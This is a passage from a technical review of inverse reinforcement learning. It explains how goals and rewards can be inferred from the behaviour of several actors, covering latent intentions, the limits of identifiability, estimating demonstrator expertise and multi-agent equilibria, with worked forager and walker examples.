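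The reverse problem arises when actors do the same thing for different reasons. One forager may pick berries to eat and another to sell. If the records cover only the picking, CoMI-IRL would put both foragers in one group and give them one reward. Grouping them by reward would not help either, because the same rewards explain both foragers' records equally well.

The order of the two stages matters more when trajectories are nearly identical. Suppose two drivers follow the same motorway for an hour, then one takes the exit for the airport while the other continues into the city. Their trajectories match at almost every step, so a measure of overall similarity might group them together. If drivers take the correct exit 99% of the time, a model of the two destinations would treat this one turn as 99-to-1 evidence for the matching destination. CoMI-IRL's vectors might also encode the turn, but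 their training doesn't give it extra weight for revealing the destination.

Mone and colleagues did not test either situation. Their experts had different rewards and behaved in visibly different ways, such as moving forwards, moving backwards or standing still. The researchers recognize that people's behaviour may differ more subtly, and suggest studies with real data and comparisons with people's stated intentions.

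CoMI-IRL was tested on new behaviours by holding back some of the experts and adding them later. It found the expected groups for Reacher and Pusher without retraining from scratch, but split Hopper and HalfCheetah into too many groups.

### Intention-conditioned value functions

Videos of people doing chores contain no rewards and no record of the commands that would make a robot do the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, 2023) presents a method that learns from such data by estimating an intention-conditioned value function, whose inputs are the current situation *s*, a possible future situation *s*₊, and an intention *z*.

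*V*(*s*, *s*₊, *z*) = expected discounted number of visits to *s*₊, starting from *s* and acting optimally for *z*

Suppose a forager's best route home passes a well once, after two steps, and never passes a certain berry bush. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value for the well given the intention to go home is 0.9², or 0.81, and the value for the bush is zero. To find out how good the route is for someone who likes wells, one multiplies each future situation's value by its reward to that person and adds up the results, much as with successor features.

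Ghosh and colleagues split this function into three parts:

*V*(*s*, *s*₊, *z*) ≈ φ(*s*) · *T*(*z*) ψ(*s*₊)

φ describes the current situation with a list of numbers, ψ does the same for the future one, and *T* is a square table of numbers that represents how the intention connects them. If this approximation is good, a weighted sum of the numbers in φ can also approximate the value of pursuing any of the modelled intentions under any reward. A robot that later receives a task can therefore start with φ and needs to learn only the weights.

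To train the function, the algorithm has to know which recorded steps an actor with intention *z* might have taken. It estimates this by calculating an advantage for a step from *s* to *s*′:

*A* = *r*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*′, *z*, *z*) − *V*(*s*, *z*, *z*)

Here *r* is the reward that defines the intention, and *V*(*s*, *z*, *z*) is the value of pursuing *z* from *s*, measured by the same reward. For example, suppose the candidate intention is to reach a bush three steps away, and only the first arrival is rewarded. The current value is 0.9³, or 0.729. A step towards the bush raises the value to 0.81, so its advantage is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, the highest possible once the values are accurate. A step away from the bush has an advantage of −0.14.

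In their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues gave steps with a negative advantage a weight of 0.1 in training and all others a weight of 0.9. The estimates for the bush therefore come mainly from steps that look like progress towards it. A step can get the higher weight through luck rather than intention, for example when a gust of wind blows a forager towards the bush.

The designers, not the actors, choose the set of candidate intentions, and the algorithm draws from it at random. In these experiments, each candidate was to reach a situation that appeared somewhere in the data. One step north may count as progress towards the well, the bush and home. Training does not compare these candidates to find out which one the actor wanted, and steps by someone wandering without a goal can also count as progress.

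A researcher could add such a comparison by checking which candidate best explains an actor's whole route. Ghosh and colleagues didn't need to, because they wanted to learn useful features for later tasks.

### Learning from other bodies and from YouTube

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether these features transfer between agents with different bodies. In a simulated task called XMagical, an agent sweeps three blocks into a goal zone. The learner, which had a gripper, first learned features from videos of gripper agents or of agents shaped like short, medium and long sticks, with 150,000 frames for each body. It then received 10,000 steps of data that included actions.

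Several methods learned useful features from the gripper videos, but only the intention-conditioned value function also led to good performance from the stick videos. A method that guessed the missing actions did fairly well with videos of the same body but failed completely with videos of other bodies, since a stick's movements are a poor guide to the commands a gripper needs.

For another test, they collected about 90 minutes of YouTube video for each of four Atari games. The videos varied in colour and angle, and one was a phone recording of a screen. The learner then trained on 30 minutes of play with recorded actions. In three of the four games, the features from the new method led to much higher final scores than the alternatives did.

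Neither test involved much conflict between the actors' goals. All the XMagical agents had the same sweeping task, and most Atari players want points. The results are good evidence that the features transfer to different bodies and images, but not that the method can separate actors who want different things.

Modelling many intentions seemed to help in simulated mazes. When Ghosh and colleagues modelled only the average behaviour in the data, performance fell in large mazes but not in medium ones. They suggest that distant goals are harder to represent without a model of deliberate behaviour. The benefit again came from considering many possible goals rather than from identifying the actors' own.

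### Later versions

In *ViVa*, Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025) trained an intention-conditioned value function on roughly 3,000 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday activities. They then trained it further on data from a simulated robot and used it to guide the robot's practice. The designer supplies a goal, and the robot receives a penalty that grows with its estimated distance from that goal. The human video improved results most when robot data was scarce, but it was not enough alone. The robot does not adopt the goals of the people in the videos, who may have been doing laundry or mowing a lawn.

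They also replaced the three-part formula with a single network because it estimated distance better. Ghosh and colleagues had likewise found that a less restricted model fitted the values better, although its features were less useful for later learning. The best design therefore depends on whether the developer wants the value function or the features.

Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the same training objective to help a learner choose its own intermediate goals. Their formula calculates the benefit of heading for a landmark before switching to the usual policy. Suppose that policy is worth 0.5 from here and 0.9 from a landmark three steps away, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step and no rewards before the landmark. The detour is then worth 0.9³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, a gain of 0.16. The method did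 better than versions without intermediate goals. As before, the designer provides the final goal as a reward, and the landmarks are part of the learner's plan.

In *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, by contrast, Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025) try to infer the intentions of the people who produced the data. They assume that large datasets come from many users with different tasks, and that two consecutive steps share an intention. One network takes a step as input and produces a hidden variable *z*. Another uses *z*, along with the situation and action just before that step, to predict where the user will be much later. A penalty limits how much information *z* can carry, so *z* should keep mainly what helps with the prediction.

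Zheng and colleagues report that, across 40 benchmark tasks, their method achieved a median 1.8-fold improvement in returns and 36% higher success rates than other pretraining methods. They also report that the hidden variable captures users' underlying intentions. The benchmark scores alone would not establish this, since a variable that tracked a user's speed or recent direction instead of their destination could also improve predictions and help a later learner. The method needs recorded actions, so it can't learn from ordinary video.

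### Testing whether a hidden variable is a goal

The word "intention" has a different meaning in each of these designs:

| Design | Where the variable comes from | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | A random draw during training | Any difference in behaviour that another network can recognize |
| CoMI-IRL | Similarity between recorded trajectories | A consistent way of behaving |
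| Ghosh and colleagues | A set of candidates chosen by the designer | A goal, but not necessarily one that any actor had |
| Zheng and colleagues | An actor's recorded step | Whatever in that step helps to predict the future |

One way to test whether a code stands for a goal or a habit is to change the circumstances so that the two lead to different behaviour. If the code stands for a target, the policy should still head there from a new starting point or when something blocks its usual route. If it stands for a manoeuvre, the policy will repeat the manoeuvre even when it no longer helps.

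Hausman and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. Their arm began each attempt in a random position, yet when there were two targets, each code consistently led it to one particular target. This suggests that the codes in that test represented destinations rather than fixed movements. The separate rewards that CoMI-IRL learned for Reacher would probably do worse on a test with a blocked route, because they penalize the alternative elbow position.

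But a policy could fail such a test simply because its training included no blocked routes. Testing the hidden variable on the actors themselves would be more informative. Researchers could infer it from an actor's behaviour before a road closes and use it to predict what the same actor does afterwards. This would work only if the actor kept the same goal.

Researchers could also ask actors what they wanted, keep the answers out of training, and check whether the hidden variable predicts them. Kuefler and Kochenderfer did this with labels for driving style, and the same procedure would work with goals. The sample would have to include people who did the same thing for different reasons, such as drivers who moved left to overtake and drivers who moved left to let someone in. Otherwise, a hidden variable that encoded only the lane change could predict the answers as well as one that encoded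 the goal.

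## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about goals

A goal is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Goals are often not identifiable from behaviour, even from a record of everything that one actor does. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But other ambiguities can leave a learner unable to tell an actor's goal from its exact opposite.

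### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose a forager has time for two steps before dark. From camp, the left path leads to a meadow and the right path leads to an empty beach. In the meadow, the forager can pick berries or walk on. Two reward functions explain a forager who goes left and picks the berries:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left path from camp | 0 | 0.9 |
| Take the right path from camp | 0 | 0 |
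| Pick berries in the meadow | 1 | 0 |
| Walk on from the meadow | 0 | −1 |

Reward function A describes a forager who wants berries, and B describes one who likes the left path and gets nothing from berries. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left and picking berries is worth 0.9 under both functions, and every other plan is worth zero. No choice the forager makes, careful or careless, could therefore be evidence for one function over the other.

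Reward B comes from reward A by potential shaping. This transformation gives each situation a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (expected potential of the next situation) − Φ(*s*)

Here the meadow has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0. Over a whole trip, the added terms cancel out except for the potential of the starting point, which no choice can affect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for noisy choice in one fixed environment, the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and the rewards for things that never happen. Shaping still leaves a lot of freedom, because a grid of 100 squares has 100 potentials to choose.

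Shaping does no harm while the environment stays the same. But suppose a landslide reroutes the paths, so the left one now leads to the beach and the right one to the meadow. A learner with reward A goes right and picks berries, while a learner with reward B still goes left and ends up on the beach.

### Goals, competence and bias

This report has so far assumed that the actor plans well and makes only random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an actor as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the actor's skill and biases. The paper then supposes that a learner knows the actor's policy perfectly and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

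For a walker who turns left at every fork, the candidates include:

- a walker who wants to go left and plans well
- a walker who wants nothing and turns left out of habit
- a walker who wants to go right and always picks the worst action.

Every reward function fits the observed policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. Watching the walker in more places may not help, because the same kind of planner can reproduce whatever the walker does there.

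Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program for the habit explanation can contain the sensible planner and reward, run them to obtain the policy, and then treat that policy as a habit, so it doesn't have to list what the actor does in every situation. This adds only a few lines, so the habit explanation is always close to the shortest possible. The explanation with the opposite goal is also about as short as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

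They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the habit one, because it has to record exactly how people's judgement goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture. The result about opposite goals is more secure, since it requires only a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

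A learner that assumes nothing about how the actor plans cannot rule out a large loss. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the actor's behaviour would make its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

### Assumptions about how people plan

People infer each other's goals all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these from behaviour alone.

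Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well goals can be inferred from behaviour under certain assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small grid worlds, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, and trained a neural network to model how a demonstrator plans. They first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. The same behaviour could still come from a demonstrator who has the opposite goal and consistently chooses the worst actions for reaching it, so they added a second assumption. One version assumed that the rewards were known for some tasks, and learned the planner from those tasks first. Another assumed that demonstrators plan nearly optimally, so it started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

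The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Plans optimally | 67.0% |
| Follows the noisy-choice formula | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without that start | 2.6% |

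The version with no near-optimal start learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, but it predicted behaviour better than the version with one. When the demonstrators were optimal and the walls of the grid moved, it predicted 72% of their actions, compared with 64% for the other version. Accurate prediction, even in new surroundings, is therefore not reliable evidence that a model has learned the rewards.

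Learning the planner can also reduce performance. For optimal demonstrators, an exact planning calculation achieved 98% of the maximum reward, while the network that learned from known rewards achieved 87%. Shah and colleagues tested only simulated demonstrators, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

A known bias can make someone's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

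### Two goals or one noisy goal

A crowd split evenly between left-seekers and right-seekers also looks the same as a crowd with no preference if each walker is observed turning only once. Observing two turns per walker can distinguish them, because 61% of walkers in the split crowd turn the same way both times, compared with 50% in the crowd with no preference.

But two turns cannot show how the crowd is split. Compare two crowds:

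- Half the walkers go left at 73% of forks, and half go left at 27%.
- A fifth of the walkers go left at 96% of forks, and the rest go left at 38%.

In both crowds, 30% of walkers turn left twice, 30% turn right twice and 39% turn once each way. One crowd is evenly divided, while the other has a minority that strongly prefers one direction and a majority that mildly prefers the other. A planner deciding where to build a path might treat the two crowds very differently.

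Two turns per walker give only two independent frequencies, but there are three unknowns (the size of one group and the rate of left turns in each group). A third turn gives a third frequency. In the first crowd, 20.5% of walkers would turn left three times, compared with 22.4% in the second. In general, *K* groups require at least 2*K* − 1 turns per walker. This assumes that the learner knows the number of groups, that nobody changes goal, and that the log shows which turns belong to the same walker.

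### One goal under different conditions

Observing several actors can reduce the ambiguity from shaping if they want the same thing but face different conditions. A forager who wants berries will switch to the right path after the landslide, a switch that reward B does not predict. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify a reward up to a constant.

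Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to check whether two environments are different enough. For each expert *i*, the reward must satisfy

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) + *vᵢ*(*s*) − γ*ᵢ* × (expected *vᵢ* of the next situation)

Here π*ᵢ* is the expert's observed policy, λ is the temperature and *vᵢ*(*s*) is the unknown value of situation *s* to that expert. Both experts have the same reward, so setting their right-hand sides equal removes *r* and leaves linear equations in the unknown values. With *S* situations there are 2*S* unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2*S* − 1 of the equations are independent. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how identification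 can fail when shaping the reward one way in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it another way in the second.

Fairly small differences between experts can be enough to identify the reward. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues could identify it when one expert's moves were random 40% of the time and the other's 20%. They could also identify it from two experts with different discount factors in the same grid. A learner that can choose the environments may need only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the number of experiments grows only logarithmically if the learner can set the rules of movement freely.

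Some preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many actors are observed. If a forager loves sunshine but cannot affect the weather, its choices will not reveal that preference. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that changes independently of the actors and of everything else. Productivity was such a variable in their model of a company's investments, and the equations had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The inferred reward still predicted the best policy when productivity became more volatile. When the researchers also specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as output and investment, the weights became exactly identifiable.

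All these results require the experts to share a reward. Suppose one forager wants berries and goes left before the landslide, while another wants to reach the beach and goes left after it. A learner that assumes they share a goal could conclude that both like the left path, when neither does.

### Estimating each actor's expertise

Actors who share a goal may still differ in skill. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present ILEED, a method that uses identity labels to estimate skill and the best policy together. It models each demonstrator's policy as a blend of the best policy π* and random choice:

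π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) = ρ*ᵢ*(*s*) π*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ*ᵢ*(*s*)) / (number of actions)

A demonstrator with expertise ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and one with ρ = 0 chooses at random. Expertise can vary by situation, so the method can learn from one person's dishwashing and another's vacuuming.

In one test, each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted well only 10% of the time in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.80, while the best demonstrator scored 0.58. On a robot task with demonstrations from six people, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest method that ignored expertise. Beliaev and colleagues also divided chess players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. Estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

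The best policy is not always identifiable. A left-seeker who goes left 73% of the time might perfectly follow a policy of going left 73% of the time, or follow an always-left policy with an expertise of 0.46. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the answer can be unique if the learner already knows which skills each situation requires and the situations overlap in those skills.

Conflicting goals are a bigger problem. If 70% of the walkers are left-seekers, the best-fitting policy favours the left. Right-seekers go left only 27% of the time, which no level of expertise can explain, because even a walker with zero expertise, choosing at random, would go left 50% of the time. The method would therefore give every right-seeker an expertise of zero, although they are just as skilled as the left-seekers.

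*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) presents a later version, IRLEED, that allows for this kind of difference. It gives each demonstrator a precision, which works like an inverse temperature, and a personal deviation from a shared reward. On grid worlds with demonstrators simulated from this model, IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than an IRL method that treated all demonstrators alike.

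But the shared reward is not unique either. Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that the model could set it to zero and attribute all behaviour to individual deviations. To discourage this, they penalize large deviations. With 70% left-seekers and 30% right-seekers, all equally precise, a squared penalty would favour a shared preference of 0.4 units for the left, the average of the walkers' preferences. This average would then count as the true reward, and each walker's actual goal as a biased version of it.

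### Narrowing down the possible rewards

A learner can keep every reward consistent with the evidence instead of choosing the one that fits best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that observing imperfect demonstrators can greatly reduce this set when the learner also observes an optimal one and knows roughly how far the others fall short. Kim and colleagues remove the need for an optimal demonstrator.

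Their method represents each demonstrator *k* by an occupancy *dₖ*, the share of discounted time they spend on each combination of situation and action. Rewards are non-negative and add up to one. Multiplying a reward *r* by the occupancy gives the demonstrator's average return, and ε*ₖ* is the declared limit on how far this falls below the best possible return. A reward stays in the set only if

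best possible return under *r* − *r* · *dₖ* ≤ ε*ₖ*

for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks when at least one of the remaining rewards would put the new demonstrator's shortfall over the declared limit.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require the limits to be loose enough to keep the true reward. They measure error by how far the truly best policy could fall short under any reward still in the set. The first guarantee limits this error to

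‖*d* − *d**‖₁ + ε

where *d** is the best policy's occupancy and *d* and ε belong to any demonstrator, or to any weighted average of them. The first term adds up the differences between the two occupancies. One nearly perfect demonstrator with a tight limit is therefore enough.

The second guarantee keeps the error below δ if every reward that would produce a larger error violates some demonstrator's constraint, even if no demonstrator is nearly perfect. Suppose that under a correct reward, a demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy is within δ of their limit. Under a wrong reward, the truly best policy falls short by more than δ. If the demonstrator also trails that policy by more than under the correct reward, their total shortfall must exceed the limit, which rules out the wrong reward. This works only if the limits are fairly tight, since a very loose limit excludes nothing.

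Kim and colleagues tested both cases on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others', so none was close to optimal. The table shows the shortfall of the best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
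|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved in the second test because it fitted what most demonstrators did, and 19 of the 20 ignored any given portal. The comparison is limited because maximum-entropy IRL used the same temperature for everyone and, unlike IRLEED, could not learn that some demonstrators were more reliable.

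In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. The rate at which the model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

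### When the actors have no goal in common

In both experiments, the demonstrators all had the same true goal and differed only in what they knew. The method depends on this. Suppose one walker always goes left, another always goes right, and someone declares both optimal. The first walker's constraint requires the left side to be worth at least as much as the right, and the second walker's requires the reverse. Only a reward of 0.5 for each side satisfies both, so the learner concludes that neither walker prefers one side to the other.

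The declared limits can also determine whose goal prevails. If the right-going walker may fall short by 0.2 while the left-going walker must be optimal, the left side can be worth anything from 0.5 to 0.6. The walkers' behaviour is the same, but the only preference the set now allows is for the left.

The set of rewards never becomes empty, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so the method gives no clear sign that its assumption has failed. The final step may provide a warning. In that step, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy, and this separation is zero for two opposed walkers who are both declared optimal. With milder conflicts, the method could still find some separation and return a reward that no demonstrator has.

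### Acting on an ambiguous goal

A learner may have to act before it can identify the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods arbitrarily pick one of the possible rewards and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action or policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the possible rewards.

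Suppose a learner knows only that the left branch is worth between one unit less and three units more than the right. If it happened to pick a reward that slightly favoured the right, it would always go right and could lose three units. Always going left could lose one unit. Going left three times in four limits the expected loss to 0.75 units, which is the best guarantee available. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task.

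The number depends on the task as well as the evidence. It is zero for a learner that only needs to match the berry-picking forager in the original landscape, because copying the forager works under both reward A and reward B. After the landslide, the best path under A differs from the best path under B, so the same evidence is no longer enough.

The worst-case rule is a cautious response to uncertainty about one true reward. If the possible rewards are instead the goals of different people, the rule becomes a way of compromising between them. It protects whoever stands to lose most, and that choice needs a justification other than uncertainty.

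### What extra information can settle

Different ambiguities call for different evidence:

| Ambiguity | Information that helps | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped versions of the same reward | Behaviour with the same goal in different environments or with different discount factors | A constant, and wishes about things no action affects |
| Strong preference or careful choice | Tasks with known rewards, which show how reliably the actor chooses | Changes in care between tasks |
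| Goal or bias | Tasks with known rewards, or an assumption that the actor plans fairly well | Biases specific to the new task |
| Two goals or one noisy goal | Several choices by each actor, with identity labels | Changes of goal within an actor's record |
| Different goal or lack of skill | Goal labels, or an independent measure of skill | Errors in the labels or the measure |

Asking actors what they wanted can help with most of these problems, but their answers are also behaviour that someone has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Actors who benefit from being misunderstood may also lie.

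## Actors who compete with or mislead one another

The methods above infer each actor's goal as if other actors' choices didn't affect what it does. When actors interact, an action may be a response to someone else instead of a sign of what the actor wants.

Suppose a small forager and a larger rival each choose between a berry patch and a mushroom wood. The rival chases the small forager away from the berries whenever they meet there. In each cell, the first number is the small forager's payoff and the second is the rival's.

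| | Rival goes to berries | Rival goes to mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Small forager goes to berries | 0, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Small forager goes to mushrooms | 2, 3 | 2, 1 |

The rival does better with berries whatever the small forager does, so the small forager settles for mushrooms. It would prefer berries if it had the patch to itself.

With noisy choice at a temperature of 1, the rival goes to the berries 88% of the time. A trip there is then worth 0.36 to the small forager on average (0.12 × 3), so it picks mushrooms 84% of the time. From these odds, single-actor IRL infers that mushrooms are worth 1.64 more than berries to the small forager. If the rival moved away, the learner would still predict mushrooms 84% of the time, but the small forager would choose berries 73% of the time.

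Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that single-actor theory can recover only an average reward for each action *a*, weighted by how often the other actor takes each action *b*:

average reward for *a* = Σ *P*(*b*) × *r*(*a*, *b*)

The estimate of 1.64 is therefore correct for a forager facing this rival, but wrong as a measure of how much it likes mushrooms.

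### Fitting everyone's rewards together

Multi-agent IRL assumes that the actors are in equilibrium, rather than that each one acts well in a fixed environment. In a Nash equilibrium, no actor could do better by changing only their own policy. The learner looks for reward functions, one for each actor, that would make the observed policies an equilibrium. Each reward can depend on everyone's actions, so contested berries can have a different value from uncontested ones.

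Early work concentrated on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward function describes both. In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) tested multi-agent inverse learning on a four-by-five grid where two players tried to score against each other. The learner knew both players' policies but not their rewards. The multi-agent method considered only rewards under which neither player could gain by switching policy, and chose the one closest to an initial guess.

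A player using the multi-agent method's rewards then played 5,000 simulated rounds in each setting against one using single-actor rewards. With two of the three initial guesses, the first player won every game that had a winner. With the third, it won 62–77%. The multi-agent method had an advantage because it used the fact that the game was zero-sum.

The initial guess can greatly affect the inferred rewards. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) reports that the weakest guesses produced rewards that gave a player no chance of winning, while the strongest produced rewards that worked about as well as the true ones.

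In general-sum games, players' interests can partly coincide. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) extends inverse reinforcement learning to some of these games. The added flexibility did not always help. In one soccer setting, a player using the new method's rewards won 32% of games and lost 36% against a player using zero-sum rewards.

### Multi-agent adversarial IRL

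Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed MA-AIRL, a method for larger games with any mixture of cooperation and conflict. The method uses an equilibrium that allows for mistakes. Players take turns revising their actions, each using the noisy-choice formula while the others' actions stay fixed. The equilibrium is the set of joint-action probabilities that the process settles into after many revisions.

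Calculating them directly is usually impractical. Yu and colleagues therefore fit the rewards using the product of each player's probability of acting as they did, given what the others did:

*P*(*a*₁, …, *aₙ* | *s*) ≈ ∏ *P*(*aᵢ* | *s*, the others' actions)

The method trains a GAIL-style discriminator for each player and splits each discriminator's score into a reward and a shaping term, to reduce the ambiguity that potential shaping causes.

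In one test, a game of keep-away, an agent headed for a target landmark while an adversary tried to work out from the agent's movements which landmark it was heading for, and to block the way. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards for MA-AIRL and for MA-GAIL, a multi-agent version of GAIL.

| Player | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent heading for the target | 0.50 | 0.72 |
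| Adversary | 0.39 | 0.67 |

MA-AIRL's average of 0.69 is a clear improvement, but it means the learned rewards account for only about half of the variation in the true ones.

In another test, three agents had to reach three landmarks together. The demonstrators scored −43, MA-AIRL −48, MA-GAIL −53 and random play −391. MA-AIRL had no information about which tasks were cooperative, but in those tasks it learned highly correlated rewards for the different agents. All the demonstrators were trained software agents, and Yu and colleagues assumed that these agents had reached a unique equilibrium.

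### Several possible equilibria

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and observing one of them reveals little about the others. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with two hunters who can each hunt stag or hare. If a learner sees both hunting stag, any of the three sets of payoffs in the table would fit this behaviour.

| Situation | True payoff to a hunter | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
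|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunter hunts stag, partner hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hunter hunts hare, partner hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

The observation shows only that stag is at least as good as hare when the partner hunts stag. If the partner switched to hare, a hunter with the true payoffs would switch too, but a hunter with either set of wrongly inferred payoffs would keep hunting stag alone.

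Freihaut and Ramponi propose using noisy choice, which they say leaves only one equilibrium. They show that the hunters' mix of choices can rule out both wrong answers if the hunters have the same payoffs but known, unequal temperatures. But noise does not always leave a single equilibrium. With the true payoffs and a temperature of 1 for both hunters, the only equilibrium has each hunting stag 94% of the time. With a temperature of 0.25 for both, the hunters could settle on hunting stag almost always or hunting hare 97% of the time.

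Even a single equilibrium may not determine the payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which it does in zero-sum games with noisy players. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, their policies provide *m* + *n* − 2 equations. Payoffs built from *d* known features are unique only when *d* of those equations are independent. When each player has two actions, there are two equations, which are too few to determine four unrelated payoffs.

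Assuming perfect play also means that a tiny difference in behaviour can greatly change which payoffs are possible. Suppose a player has chosen the same action in every recorded game. The alternative could be much worse if the player never takes it, but if the player takes it even once in a million games, an exact Nash equilibrium requires the two actions to be equally good. No realistic amount of data can separate these cases. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove that the set of possible payoffs can be impossible to learn for this reason. Allowing players to fall slightly short of their best reply makes the set learnable, but a smaller allowance can require much more data.

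### Changing what the rival does

The small forager's liking for berries would show if the rival changed its habits. Suppose that in one season the rival goes to the berries only half the time, and the small forager knows this. It then chooses mushrooms 62% of the time, a reward difference of 0.5. Let *x* be the value of contested berries and *y* the value of uncontested ones, both compared with mushrooms. The two seasons give

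0.88*x* + 0.12*y* = −1.64

0.50*x* + 0.50*y* = −0.50

The solution is *x* = −2 and *y* = 1, which are the true values. (This assumes that the learner knows the temperature and that the rival's choice does not affect the value of mushrooms.)

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, turn this idea into an algorithm for a leader who can choose a policy and watch how a follower responds. They prove that in some games, a leader who sees responses to only one fixed policy cannot be guaranteed to make good decisions, however many responses the leader observes. Their algorithm picks the policy expected to reveal the most about the follower's reward. The upper bound on the leader's loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the bound takes about four times as many observations.

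In a simulation of rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from examples of equilibrium play. The algorithm assumes that the poacher responds to each patrol policy as if there were no later rounds. But a poacher who knew about the experiment might avoid a favourite area for a while to mislead the rangers.

### Actors who are not in equilibrium

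Actors can fail to reach an equilibrium because they misjudge each other. In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) simulated two drivers who were each wrong about which lane the other wanted. The drivers became overcautious and blocked each other. An observer who assumed that the drivers knew each other's goals might conclude that both wanted to stay in their lanes.

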